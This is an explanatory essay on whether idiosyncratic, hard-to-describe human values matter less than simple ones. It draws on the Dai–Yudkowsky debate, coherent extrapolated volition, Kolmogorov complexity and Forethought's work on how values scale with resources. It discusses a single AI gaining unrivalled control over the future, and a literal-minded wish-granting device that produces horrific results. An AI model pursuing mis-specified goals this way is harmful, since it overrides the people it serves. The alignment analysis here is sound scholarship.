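# Are arbitrary, incompressible human values less important to preserve than simple ones?

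## The question and the exchange that raised it

People want many things for their own sake, and these differ in how much it takes to describe them and in how people came to want them. The wish for suffering to end can be stated in one line, and anyone who holds it can say something in its favour. Humans like salt, by contrast, because of the conditions their ancestors lived in, and a species with a different past might have craved something else and been no worse off. Much of what people care about, such as what they find funny and how they like to be comforted, seems more like the taste for salt. It came from evolution, culture and personal history, and often no short principle covers it.

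Whether arbitrary, incompressible human values are less important to preserve than simple ones is a question in ethics, but it took its present form in an online argument about artificial intelligence (AI) in 2008 and 2009. In this debate, preserving a value means keeping it effective in whatever shapes the future. A museum of human jokes would not preserve humour in that sense if nobody remained who wanted to laugh. The question also conflates two properties. A value is incompressible when no description much shorter than a full list of its details can capture it. It is arbitrary when people hold it because of how their history happened to go, with no further reason to hold it rather than another. A liking for salt, for example, is arbitrary but can be stated in very few words.

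### Ends, means and utility functions

The dispute concerns terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist whose blog posts set off much of the argument, distinguished them from instrumental values, which are wanted as a means to something else, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). In his example, someone who wants chocolate wants to drive to the supermarket, and so wants the car keys. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop, and the person no longer has a reason to want the keys, which had only instrumental value. The value of enjoying chocolate doesn't depend on a further consequence, and LessWrong's *terminal vs instrumental*, an entry on the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, uses it as an example of a terminal value. Hardly anyone minds giving up an instrumental want once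 it stops serving its end, but giving up a terminal value needs an argument because there is no further end to judge it by.

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. To compare risky actions, the agent calculates the expected utility of each action by multiplying each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adding up the products. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility. The function may have many terms, such as one for pleasure and one for friendship, and those terms may grow at different rates as the agent gains resources.

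Real people fit this picture loosely at best. The AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value* equates an AI's terminal value with maximizing its utility or reward function, and adds that nobody knows how well the notion applies to living things. Wei Dai, the computer engineer who argued against Yudkowsky, raised a similar doubt in 2009. A program might pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Because these choices run in a circle, no numbers assigned to A, B and C can reproduce them. So both men are idealizing when they speak of parts of a person's utility function.

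### One AI and the values of the future

Ordinarily nobody gets to decide which human values the future will keep, but in 2008 Yudkowsky took seriously a scenario in which somebody would. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts in which he and Hanson argued about it on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The scenario builds on an argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, who pointed out that a machine more intelligent than its makers would also be better at designing machines. It could build a better successor, or rewrite itself, and the successor could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky pictured it starting with one small team and one program, and he thought the program could improve so much so fast that no rival would catch up.

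On his account, such an AI would at first improve itself haphazardly, and its values might drift. Later it would become able to guarantee that its changes preserved its goals, and its values would then stay fixed forever. If the AI had no rivals, the values it held at that point would determine the future. Yudkowsky used the term Friendly AI for a machine whose makers had got its values right beforehand.

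Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, found the scenario implausible. He read Yudkowsky as predicting growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky disputed the figure and said his argument would hold equally well if the rise took two years. When they debated in person in 2011, Hanson still gave the scenario only a small chance, though he thought it worth guarding against. In 2008 he had said that he expected values to keep changing under competition, as they always have. Yudkowsky objected that a future in which very few agents share your utility function should, on the face of it, contain very little that you would count as good. He asked Hanson for an example of such a change, and for something Hanson expected to turn out well even if almost nobody in that future valued it. As an example of a change, Hanson imagined human minds running as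 software who would be only mildly upset at dying if many recent copies of them lived on, which did not strike him as terrible.

Yudkowsky's challenge arises wherever someone can influence what later agents will want, however fast the takeover is. The scenario of a single AI makes that influence final, because a value left out at the start cannot be added later.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as a way to decide what a Friendly AI should value. He held that an English sentence like "make people happy" could not describe those values, and he objected to programmers installing a collection of things they happened to approve of. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, on a reference site he helped found, explains CEV more plainly. The AI would do what people now alive would want it to do if they knew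 everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had better self-control. It would act on those wants only so far as most people, improved in this way, would predictably share them. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the procedure as a prediction that the AI repeats for humanity as a whole, looking for the desires that converge.

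CEV draws on the philosophical idea of reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements agree after full reflection. It is attractive here because it is meant to preserve the details of human values that people would still want on reflection and would largely agree about, without anyone having to list them.

### The exchange of December 2008

On 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky published "What I Think, If Not Why", a list of his positions that he warned did not include arguments for them. Dai criticized CEV in the comments. Yudkowsky had recently criticized researchers who hoped to get intelligence out of neural networks without understanding how intelligence works. Dai thought the same criticism applied to CEV, with "intelligence" replaced by "moral growth". He also complained that "reflective equilibrium" seemed to mean only that a mind could think of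 no more changes it wanted to make, which left open what should count as a change it wanted.

Yudkowsky replied that the two cases differ. Someone who builds an intelligence is trying to make it rational, which doesn't require it to resemble a human being, but the only physical record of morality is in human brains. Dai then suggested a different order of work. People could first understand human morality and moral growth well enough to describe a person's morality from a brain scan, or from behaviour or words, and only then program it into an AI.

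Yudkowsky made the claim about compression in answer to this. He wrote that the criterion for intelligence reduces to a very simple notion, roughly getting things done whatever the goal. An agent can learn the rest by observation, and if its idea of intelligence is somewhat wrong, it can correct it because it will see that what it is doing isn't working. "Morality does not compress," he went on. Nobody can learn it by studying the nonhuman world or doing logic, and getting all the details correct requires looking at human brains.

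The point about correction in this reply best explains why detail worried him. An agent with a poor grasp of intelligence fails at what it attempts and can notice that, but one with slightly wrong values may succeed at everything it attempts and have no experience that shows it something is missing.

Dai objected that Yudkowsky could not mean the sentence literally, because something that does not compress at all is random, and human morality obviously has many regularities. He suggested a weaker reading, that morality is too hard to compress into a description small enough for humans to understand. He added that evidence was also missing for the intelligence side of the comparison. Dai is surely right about the wording, but this does little damage to Yudkowsky's argument, which requires only the weaker claim that any description people could write down would leave out some part of human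 morality.

Dai then asked how much the remainder matters. He wrote that maybe people don't need to preserve all of the "incompressible idiosyncrasies" in human morality.

### Dai's argument from power

The comment that followed is short, and it is easier to assess with its steps laid out:

1. Individuals in the future will have many orders of magnitude more power than people have today.
2. When power grows that much, the values that grow fastest with it come to dominate all the others.
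3. The incompressible idiosyncrasies are not among those fast-growing values.
4. Trying to keep every value raises the risk of losing the most important ones.

From these it follows that people should be willing to let the idiosyncrasies go in order to protect the rest.

Dai illustrated the second premise with two values, one that grows in proportion to the resources behind it and one that grows with their logarithm. Multiplying the resources by a million makes the first value a million times as large but adds only six units to the second, using base-10 logarithms. Dai said that values of the logarithmic kind would be "lost in the noise". Whether human values really grow in these ways needs to be tested separately. Another commenter in the thread had already asked a more basic question, which was how anyone knew that human goodness scales at all. The commenter suggested that it might make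 sense only near our present level of capability, and that a nearly unlimited agent acting on it could produce something monstrous.

Dai never states the third premise. He treats the idiosyncrasies and the values that scale badly as the same values, and he hopes that people who cannot understand all of morality may still understand "the most important parts". He doesn't show that values that are hard to describe also scale badly, or that values that scale well are easy to understand. A love of literature has no short description, but a reader may keep finding value in new books for as long as anyone writes them, while a taste for salt is easy to describe and a small amount satisfies it.

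The fourth premise has the most support in the text. Dai granted that throwing away part of one's own utility function looks like a mistake, but he credited Peter de Blanc, another participant in these discussions, with seeing that it can be the best choice if no feasible alternative has a higher expected utility under the original function. Suppose a future with every human value intact is worth 100, a future without the idiosyncratic ones is worth 95, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If the complete version has a one in ten chance of success and the trimmed version two in ten, the expected values are 10 and 19, so the trimmed version is the better choice. The missing values keep their full weight in this calculation, and dropping them is better only because trying to save them makes failure more likely.

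Dai thought the probability of CEV failing was "quite large" because it needs help from an AI that is not yet Friendly, and nobody knew how to get such an AI to do anything safely, let alone something this complicated. If the first attempt went wrong, people could lose even their most important values. He was more cautious about his conclusion, writing "maybe" both at the start of the comment and before his hope of understanding the parts that matter.

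### The argument from accident

Early in 2009, under another of Yudkowsky's posts, Dai gave a different kind of reason. He had sorted human values by their evolutionary origins. Expanding on that list, he wrote that some of them do not deserve a permanent place in the utility function of a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. His examples were the tastes for salt and sugar, which he regarded as accidents of history, due to peculiarities of the environment in which humans evolved. He would not hesitate "(too much)" to change them in himself, perhaps in favour of more interesting and exotic tastes. He raised a similar doubt about reproduction, a value he had because it served his genes.

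This argument doesn't depend on power or risk, so if it works, it works even when keeping the taste for salt requires no sacrifice and endangers nothing. It also applies to a different set of values, because it disqualifies a value based on how people came to have it, regardless of how long its description is. The argument is only against fixing a taste in place forever, so people could still keep it for as long as they like it. Still, in wishing for more interesting tastes, Dai was placing one human value, the liking for what is new and interesting, above another, and that liking also has an evolutionary history.

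Yudkowsky held that a future that did not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. He thought human value has several parts that could each ruin the whole if lost. His main example was boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over.

### Three questions

Dai and Yudkowsky sometimes answer different questions, and a reader can agree with Dai on one and with Yudkowsky on another.

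The question is whether arbitrary or incompressible values matter less morally, so that a world without them is missing less than a world without some simple value that people care about just as strongly. Dai's remarks about salt and sugar are relevant, and a good answer would have to explain why a value's origin should have any effect on how much it matters.

Whether losing such values is less dangerous depends on what else would be lost with them. A value that matters little in itself may still be needed to preserve something that matters more. Yudkowsky makes this kind of point about boredom, and evidence that boredom is an evolutionary accident would not refute it. Someone could agree with Dai that accidents of history don't specially deserve to be preserved and still fear the effects of removing one.

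When people cannot save everything, they may be right to give up such values without thinking them worthless, just as a crew in a storm may throw useful cargo overboard. Dai's 2008 argument is mainly of this kind, and it uses the premises about power to pick out which values should go. It therefore depends heavily on people being unable to save everything. If they could keep the idiosyncratic values without any added risk to the rest, the argument would give them no reason to drop any, because even a value that contributes a negligible amount still adds something to the total.

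## What it means for a value to be incompressible

When Dai wrote of "incompressible idiosyncrasies", he was using a term from the branch of computer science that studies how short a description can get. Its central measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and the object is itself a string of bits. In symbols,

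K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

Here x is the object, p is a program, |p| is its length in bits, and U is the computer or programming language that runs it. The formula doesn't include running time, so a program that takes a billion years to finish counts the same as one that takes a second.

A string that repeats 01 a million times is two million bits long, but a program can produce it from an instruction to repeat 01 and the number of repeats, which takes about 20 bits to write. Doubling the string's length adds only one bit to that number. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) contrasts strings of this kind with 011001011010110101, which looks random and may have no description much shorter than itself.

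Most strings have no short description because there are too few short programs. Shen (2015) explains in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that there are fewer than 2ⁿ programs shorter than n bits, and each produces at most one string. More than 99% of the strings of any given length can therefore be shortened by at most seven bits.

No general method calculates K(x). A short program that produces x proves that K(x) is no larger than that program's length, but a failed search for one doesn't prove that none exists, because a better search might succeed. Shen also presents Gregory Chaitin's theorem that any formal system of mathematics whose theorems are all true has a limit above which it cannot prove any string's complexity to be. Shen roughly estimates that this limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of system. If someone tosses a coin a million times and records the results,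 the record's complexity is almost certainly higher than that, but such a system can't prove it.

Anyone who thinks that human values compress could settle the dispute about morality by producing a short description of them. Yudkowsky, who thought that they don't, has to rely on failed attempts to find one and on reasons for expecting further attempts to fail.

### The choice of language

K(x) depends on U, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another, but the difference is limited. A machine that runs only U can run a program written in language V if the program is preceded by an interpreter for V. The complexity of x in U is therefore at most its complexity in V plus the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, so works such as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) usually leave out the U.

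The constant can matter more than everything else for an object as small as a single value. According to *Algorithmic Data Analytics, Small Data Matters and Correlation versus Causation* (2013), the universal machine typically has a length in the hundreds to thousands, and the choice of machine affects measured complexity most for strings shorter than that. Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic complexity for psychology*, warn that two machines can rank short strings differently by complexity, and that there is no objective reason to treat any one machine as the default. *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out that for every sequence, some machine gives it the lowest possible complexity.

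Someone could design a language with a one-symbol command for humour and no word for pleasure, and in that language humour would be the simpler value. English has a single word for each, but neither word would help a machine with no prior information about humans.

The constant matters little for claims about human values as a whole. If they take millions of bits to describe, an interpreter of a few thousand bits barely changes the total. But Dai proposed to keep some values and give up others, which requires comparing individual values, and the measure is least reliable for those comparisons.

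### What the listener already knows

People seldom describe anything from nothing. Shen imagines sending a string x to a friend in as few bits as possible. If she already has a similar string y, the message can be much shorter. The length of the shortest such message is the conditional complexity of x given y:

K(x | y) = min { |p| : U(p, y) = x }

The program now gets y as a second input. The shortest program that outputs x is then at most a constant longer than K(x), because a program can ignore y.

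Let x be a person's sense of humour and y be ordinary knowledge of human life. "She likes jokes at her own expense" conveys a lot to a listener who has that knowledge. A listener without it would first need an account of people, speech, pride and embarrassment, so K(x) may be enormous while K(x | y) is modest. The same is true of values usually called simple, since "more pleasure is better" is a short sentence because its readers already know what pleasure is.

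In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky illustrates how much such a sentence can leave out by imagining a programmer who tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation. The programmer then has to explain that people want their friends to be real, and the AI asks what makes a friendship good. The AI could not have worked out any of these answers from the earlier ones. If the example is fair, happiness is simple only to a listener who already understands most of what humans mean by it. When people call a value simple, they normally mean that they can state it briefly to other people, and comparing simple values with incompressible ones makes most sense if we hold that shared knowledge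 fixed.

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky describes a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user wishes for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The device grants the wish by exploding the gas main, which throws her body into the sky. If the user rules out explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck. Each added condition makes the wish longer. A genie that shared all the user's standards would need only the instruction "do what I should wish for", or no instruction at all. The length of the wish therefore depends on whether the listener already shares the user's values.

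In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky said that people had misread the essay as a claim that a superintelligent machine could not understand or predict human values. He meant it to be about how much information the machine's goals must contain. A machine could know human life so thoroughly that a few words would pick out human values from everything else it knew, and still not care about them.

The complexity-of-value thesis therefore leaves room for short descriptions that point to human values without listing them. Yudkowsky's version is that no solution is both simple and "non-meta", and a comment under Arbital's *Complexity of value* gives coherent extrapolated volition as an example of a "meta" solution. Pointing has its own difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that a preference for simple explanations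 is not enough to recover what people want from what they do.

Yudkowsky also considers a short program that finds human values by brute force. It would rerun the evolution of intelligent life, creating and discarding a hundred billion species until one closely resembled humanity. Because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, this program would give human values low complexity, however detailed they are. He excludes it because it would need an absurd amount of computing power and would do terrible things to the beings it created. His claim is therefore about descriptions that people could acceptably use in practice, and Kolmogorov complexity in the strict sense only approximates it.

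### Random, hard to express and many-sided

In the mathematical theory, an incompressible string is random. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* calls such strings patternless, since any pattern would allow a shorter description. Dai pointed out in 2008 that human morality is not incompressible in this sense.

A compressible set of values can still have high complexity. Suppose that a full record of someone's moral judgements takes a billion bits and that the shortest program that produces it takes ten million. The record compresses a hundredfold, but ten million bits is still far more than anyone could write down from memory. The program cannot be compressed much further, or it would not be the shortest. After every regularity has been used to shorten the record, a patternless remainder is left, and Dai's idiosyncrasies are best understood as values that fall mostly into this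 remainder.

A value can be hard to put into words without being incompressible. Native speakers of a language follow rules of grammar that few of them could state, and some of those rules are short. A telephone directory is easy to dictate, though it can hardly be compressed. When people can't say what they find beautiful, this is weak evidence that beauty is complex, because they might be following a short rule that they have never noticed.

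A value that applies in many situations may still be compressible. Fairness applies to wages, queues and inheritance, but one principle might cover most of these cases. A value that applies in only one situation, such as a preference for a certain tune at one's funeral, may depend on countless details.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* defines its thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules can't sum them up. Both this page and Yudkowsky's begin their case with the moral philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people and cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes life, consciousness and health, pleasure and happiness, knowledge and wisdom, beauty, love and friendship, a just distribution of goods, achievement, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure and a good reputation.

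Some of these values may only be means to others. Perhaps people want freedom because it makes them happy, for example. Yudkowsky tests such reductions by asking what a powerful agent would do if it cared only about the supposed end. An agent that cared only about happiness might give people more freedom if it had little power, but with enough power it would find a more efficient method, such as producing a vast number of brains fixed at maximum happiness, with no freedom involved. If that outcome seems to lack something, then freedom is not only a means to happiness.

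The test works well for showing that the items are distinct, but a list of distinct items can be short, as Frankena's is at a few lines. The thesis also requires that the items themselves be long to define. Yudkowsky thinks many of them are, since a definition would have to separate the valuable forms of, say, pleasure from the worthless ones.

Yudkowsky argues that we should expect attempts at compression to fail because most strings don't compress. Only about one in 10²⁴ strings of 1,000 bytes can be shortened to 990 bytes, a saving of 80 bits. This argument is weak because human values, unlike strings drawn at random, have causes that leave regularities behind. Photographs compress, for example, even though most possible grids of coloured dots don't. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no central demonstration that every proposed simplification must fail.

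His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) makes a more detailed argument, based on evolution. Natural selection favours genes by a single standard, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves, counting those it helps its relatives to pass on. Yet humans do not want only that. A creature that did would eat because it had worked out that food leads to offspring, and would have no interest in sex with contraception.

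Humans are nothing like this, which Yudkowsky attributes to the order in which our abilities evolved. Brains learned from rewards long before any animal could reason about distant consequences. An animal cannot foresee that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and breed in spring, but it can find fat delicious. So selection favoured brains that found whatever had tended to lead to offspring rewarding, and food, sex, status, alliances and discovery each came to have its own reward. When human ancestors became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get these existing rewards. Adding this ability took a much smaller change than rebuilding the brain around the idea of fitness, which nobody had until very recently. Selection for fitness alone had produced "a thousand shards of desire", and people kept pursuing them after they stopped leading to offspring.

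The essay makes a strong case that human drives are many and do not reduce to one another, and the popularity of contraception is hard to explain otherwise. It gives much less evidence about how long a full description of those drives would be. If each of a thousand drives took 50 bits to state to someone who knows human life, the whole set would take 50,000 bits, or about a thousand words of plain text. Yudkowsky believes the true figure is large, and wrote in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* that finite complexity need not be small, but the evolutionary story alone doesn't provide a number.

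The story is also about drives, and people don't regard all their drives as worth having. LessWrong Wiki allows that only some human values may matter morally, and that these may be a manageable set. A person could accept everything in the essay and still hold that morality is fairly simple. It is a separate question whether simplicity counts in favour of a moral view, as Occam's razor suggests it does for scientific theories.

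### Complex values and complex worlds

In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* (2010), Dai accepted that human values are complex but argued that the complexity of an agent's values doesn't determine the complexity of the world it will make. He imagined an alien who has all the values of a typical human but also wants, far more than anything else, to fill the universe with "orgasmium", a hypothetical substance that consists of nothing but pleasure. As long as the alien can't do this, he lives much as a human would. If he passes his values to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up full of orgasmium, so values more complex than a human's lead to an almost uniform outcome.

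Dai added that simple values need not lead to simple outcomes. Natural selection illustrates this, although it doesn't literally have values. Its standard can be stated in one sentence, yet it led to foxes, rabbits and people who listen to Bach. Similarly, a Go player who wants only to win has an equally simple goal, but may play games that experts study for years.

Wanting a rich and varied future is therefore a poor reason to insist on complex values, because a goal with a short description might produce plenty of variety. The variety might also be worthless. Most people would see little good in a galaxy of intricate machinery with nobody conscious in it.

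### Bits and weights

The definition of K(x) says nothing about how much anyone cares about x. In a utility function with several terms, the description of each term fixes what it refers to, and a weight fixes how much it counts. An invented example shows how far these can come apart. Suppose that a person has three values, with these lengths and weights:

| Value | Length in bits | Weight | Weight per bit |
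|---|---|---|---|
| Less suffering | 50 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Fairness | 200 | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Humour | 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

Each weight is the share of the future's total worth that would be lost without that value, and the weights add up to 1. For simplicity, the example assumes that the three contributions add together and that the descriptions share no parts.

Dropping humour saves 10,000 of the 10,250 bits, or about 98%, and loses 30% of the value. If humour had a different weight, dropping it would save the same 98%, but the loss would be 1% at a weight of 0.01 and 90% at a weight of 0.9. Changing the weight alters one short number and has no effect on the 10,000 bits that describe humour. So the length of a value's description, by itself, gives no reason to think that the value matters less.

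The length of a value's description might still correlate with its importance in practice. People may draw many fine distinctions where they care a great deal, so the values with long descriptions would tend to be the important ones. Yudkowsky's imagined conversation about happiness suggests this, because each detail the programmer adds rules out something horrible. But evolution could also have left people with many details they would hardly miss, such as exactly how ticklish they are. Nobody has measured description length or importance for real human values, and the correlation could be positive or negative.

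Dai's proposal is better described in terms of file compression. Lossless programs such as zip restore the original file exactly, and Kolmogorov complexity is the ideal limit of that kind of compression. Formats for photographs and music are usually lossy. They discard detail that people barely notice, and their designers ask how much quality is lost for each bit saved. Dai was proposing lossy compression of human values, which requires asking how much value is lost for each bit dropped.

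In the table, humour has the least weight per bit, so someone with room for only 250 bits should keep the other two values, which make up 70% of the total weight. Humour would still be the one to drop if its weight were 0.9 and the other two shared the remaining 0.1 in the same proportion as before, because it would have about 0.00009 per bit and fairness about 0.00014. But dropping it would then lose nine-tenths of everything the person cares about. People can use weight per bit to decide what to give up first if they must give something up. Whether they must depends on the risk of keeping the extra bits, and in Dai's 2008 argument keeping them meant a higher chance of losing everything.

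Humour could also be trimmed instead of dropped entirely. Perhaps the first 1,000 bits of its description secure 0.29 of its 0.3, and the other 9,000 bits add only the last 0.01, which would favour trimming. Or perhaps a sense of humour with a tenth of its description missing isn't funny at all. Yudkowsky calls this kind of loss the fragility of value, and he lists it as a separate claim from complexity. To tell which is right, people would have to judge the trimmed version by the standards of the original. The designers of a picture format can show viewers compressed photographs, but nobody can yet show people a future with a trimmed sense of humour and ask whether they miss anything.

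## Which values matter most when resources grow

Dai's argument from power relies on the fastest-growing values coming to dominate the rest. Whether they do depends on how much value each further unit of resources adds. Resources here are the matter, energy, space and time that a civilization can use.

A value has linear returns if every unit of resources adds the same amount. If a charity restores sight at a fixed cost per operation, a donor who cares equally about every patient gets twice as much of what they want by giving twice as much. With logarithmic returns, every doubling of resources adds the same amount. Comfort seems to grow roughly this way with income. A family may gain as much comfort when its income rises from $20,000 to $40,000 as when it rises from $40,000 to $80,000. With bounded returns, the total value can't exceed some limit, however many resources are added. For someone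 who wants a warm house, the first radiator helps a lot, but more radiators add nothing once the house is warm enough.

### Dividing ten billion units

Suppose that a person has a detailed value with logarithmic returns and a simple value with linear returns. The detailed value is worth 1000·log₁₀(1+x) when it gets x units of resources, and the simple one is worth y when it gets y units. There are 10¹⁰ units in all, so the total is

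V = 1000·log₁₀(1+x) + (10¹⁰ − x)

Moving one unit of resources to the detailed value reduces the simple value by exactly 1 and increases the detailed value by about 434/(1+x), which is more than 1 until x reaches about 433. The best split therefore allocates 433 units to the detailed value, which produce about 2,640 units of value. Subtracting the 433 lost from the simple value leaves a net contribution of about 2,200 out of 10¹⁰, or one part in 4.5 million.

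The detailed value gets the same 433 units however large the total is, as long as there are that many to give. Its importance changes enormously all the same:

| Total units | Units for the detailed value | Its share of all value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 433 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 433 | 0.26% |
| 10,000,000,000 | 433 | 0.00003% |

Dai's scaling premise fits this example well. With 1,000 units, this person would seem to care mainly about the detailed value, but with ten billion, losing it would hardly change the total. Keeping it, however, takes only one unit in 23 million, and those units produce six times what they would have produced elsewhere. Scarce resources therefore can't be the reason to drop it, so Dai's conclusion needs another reason, such as his claim that trying to save everything makes failure more likely.

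The result also depends on how much the person cares about the detailed value, represented here by the multiplier of 1000. If the multiplier were above about 23 billion, all ten billion units should go to the detailed value. A linear value always overtakes a logarithmic one eventually, but a civilization might run out of resources first. Dai didn't estimate the weights, so it is unclear whether "many orders of magnitude" is enough.

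He was also writing about a whole mass of idiosyncrasies, and many small contributions can add up. A thousand values like the one in the example would together contribute 2.2 million, still only 0.02% of the total. If there were a million of them, dropping them all would lose about 18%.

Some values can't be satisfied with a small share of resources. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, who work on the long-term future at the research organisation Forethought, mention environmentalist views on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of the reachable cosmos as a permanent nature preserve. Satisfying such a view would leave almost nothing for a linear value. Other values can sometimes be served by the same resources. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a society whose members are both very blissful and very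 wise, which would nearly satisfy both people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom.

### Whether detailed values scale badly

Two sets of values can be about equally hard to describe and still scale very differently, which is a reason to doubt the link Dai assumed between being hard to describe and scaling badly. Suppose it takes a million bits to describe what makes a human life good. One person counts every such life equally, and another counts the logarithm of their number. Their values have almost the same description length, since both include the million bits and the rule for adding up lives takes only a few more. If detailed values do tend to scale badly, it must be because of some fact about human psychology.

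More resources would plausibly always help fulfil some intricate values. A person may want there to be lives full of friendship, teasing and private jokes, and may care about the billionth such life as much as the first. By contrast, the wish that no one go hungry is simple, and once everyone has enough to eat, more resources do not help fulfil it.

A preference doesn't have more merit because spending on it grows quickly. As people get richer, Forethought expects them to spend more and more on the preferences whose returns diminish most slowly, which may be selfish. Someone might want to own galaxies as collector's items, or to see ever more shrines to their own image. A rule that preserved whatever scales best would preserve the wish for shrines and treat the wish to end hunger as negligible. The essay also offers weak evidence from the present that billionaires give away only about 6%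 of their income, assuming they earn 5% a year on their wealth, even though their own comforts must have stopped improving much long ago.

Everyday experience of diminishing returns can also mislead. A footnote to *No Easy Eutopia* observes that at familiar scales most resources become less useful as a means to a further end, which leaves open whether additional amounts of the end itself are worth less. For example, a second blanket does less than the first to keep someone warm, but it doesn't follow that keeping a second person warm matters less than keeping the first person warm.

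### When uniformity saturates

*The Saturation View* (2026), a Forethought draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney, nearly reverses Dai's pairing. It compares two worlds of the same size. In one, a vast number of people lead very good and very different lives. In the other, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in the first. MacAskill thinks the varied world is better, but most theories of how to value populations imply the opposite. According to these theories, raising everyone in the varied world to the level of its best-off member would improve it. The improved world would then be exactly as good as the world of copies, because both would have the same number of people at the same level of welfare. The world of copies must therefore be better than the original varied world.

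MacAskill proposes instead that the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar experiences exist. He compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel, each with a small lamp over it. A good experience brightens its own point and those nearby, but it adds less brightness to an area that is already bright. He suggests that Michelangelo's *David* is similar, since the first carving seems worth more than any replica, and replicas seem worth less the more of them there are.

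A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose spending x units of resources on one kind of life has a value of 1000·log₁₀(1+x). Spending ten billion units on a single kind then yields a value of 10,000, while spreading them evenly over a million very different kinds yields a total of about four billion. Extra resources therefore stop adding much value far sooner in the repetitive future.

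This supports preserving detailed values less than it may seem, because "create many different kinds of good life" is itself a short instruction. A future could be full of variety and contain nothing that people now would recognise as funny. *The Reified Referent*, a critique of the saturation view, also suggests that variety could be useful only as a means to something else, such as exploration. MacAskill answers this kind of doubt by imagining someone who could relive one perfect experience forever without getting bored. He thinks most people would still choose a varied life, which would suggest that they want variety for its own sake.

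On the saturation view, even a perfectly varied world has a maximum value. A commenter on the Forethought newsletter asked why value should have a hard ceiling, since a logarithm also gives diminishing returns but never stops rising. One reason is that a ceiling prevents a tiny chance of an enormous good from outweighing everything else, and a logarithm would not.

### The detail inside a linear value

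A value that scales well may still contain a lot of detail. Classical utilitarians have the simple-sounding goal of maximizing total happiness minus suffering, which grows linearly with the number of happy beings. Forethought argues that two people could share this goal and still disagree about what an ideal future looks like, because they would have to settle what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and what sizes and types of brain produce them most efficiently. Forethought doubts that people with different intuitions would reach the same answers through reflection, unless there are moral facts to discover.

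Errors in this kind of detail grow with resources. In the earlier example, dropping the separate detailed value meant a loss of 2,200. Suppose someone shortens the description of the simple value, and each unit of resources produces 1% less of what the person originally cared about. The loss is 100 million, about 45,000 times as much. Dai's reasoning could therefore justify discarding a taste that stands alone, but it doesn't justify simplifying the description of pleasure. If anything, it implies that this description needs more care as the future gets larger.

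### Linear and bounded value in "Better Futures"

The 2025 Forethought series "Better Futures", which includes *No Easy Eutopia*, is the fullest recent treatment of these questions. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask how many of the futures open to humanity come close to the best it could feasibly achieve. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1. Any other future has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise.

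Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time. They are happy and free, there is very little suffering, and nature on Earth has recovered. Most people would probably place this future near the top of the scale. On a linear view, its value is near zero because it is confined to the solar system. Even a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would use only one of the 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is therefore better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

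The same choice tests Dai's argument. If someone would insist on the guaranteed utopia, a linear function doesn't fit their preferences, at least at that scale. The values that Dai expected to dominate would then level off too and stop outgrowing the rest. Suppose that a person's simple values can contribute at most 10,000 units of value and their detailed ones at most 3,000. In a future rich enough to reach both limits, losing the detailed values removes 23% of the total, however much richer the future becomes.

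Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are harder to satisfy than they seem. They call a view "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. Linear views are fussy about both how many resources are used and what they are used for, since a few uses probably produce far more value per unit of resources than the rest.

Some bounded views cap the total value of the universe. If the universe is as large as leading theories suggest, it probably contains a vast number of other civilizations, so humanity can add only a tiny amount to the total. Any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch, so these views are approximately linear within humanity's reach, and fussy for the same reasons as linear views.

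Moorhouse and MacAskill don't discuss what this step implies for idiosyncratic values. If other civilizations exist, many of them may produce pleasure, but very few are likely to produce human jokes. Suppose each value has its own ceiling for the universe as a whole. More pleasure could then add little, while more human humour would still add a lot. On that assumption, humanity should take most care to supply the accidental products of its own history.

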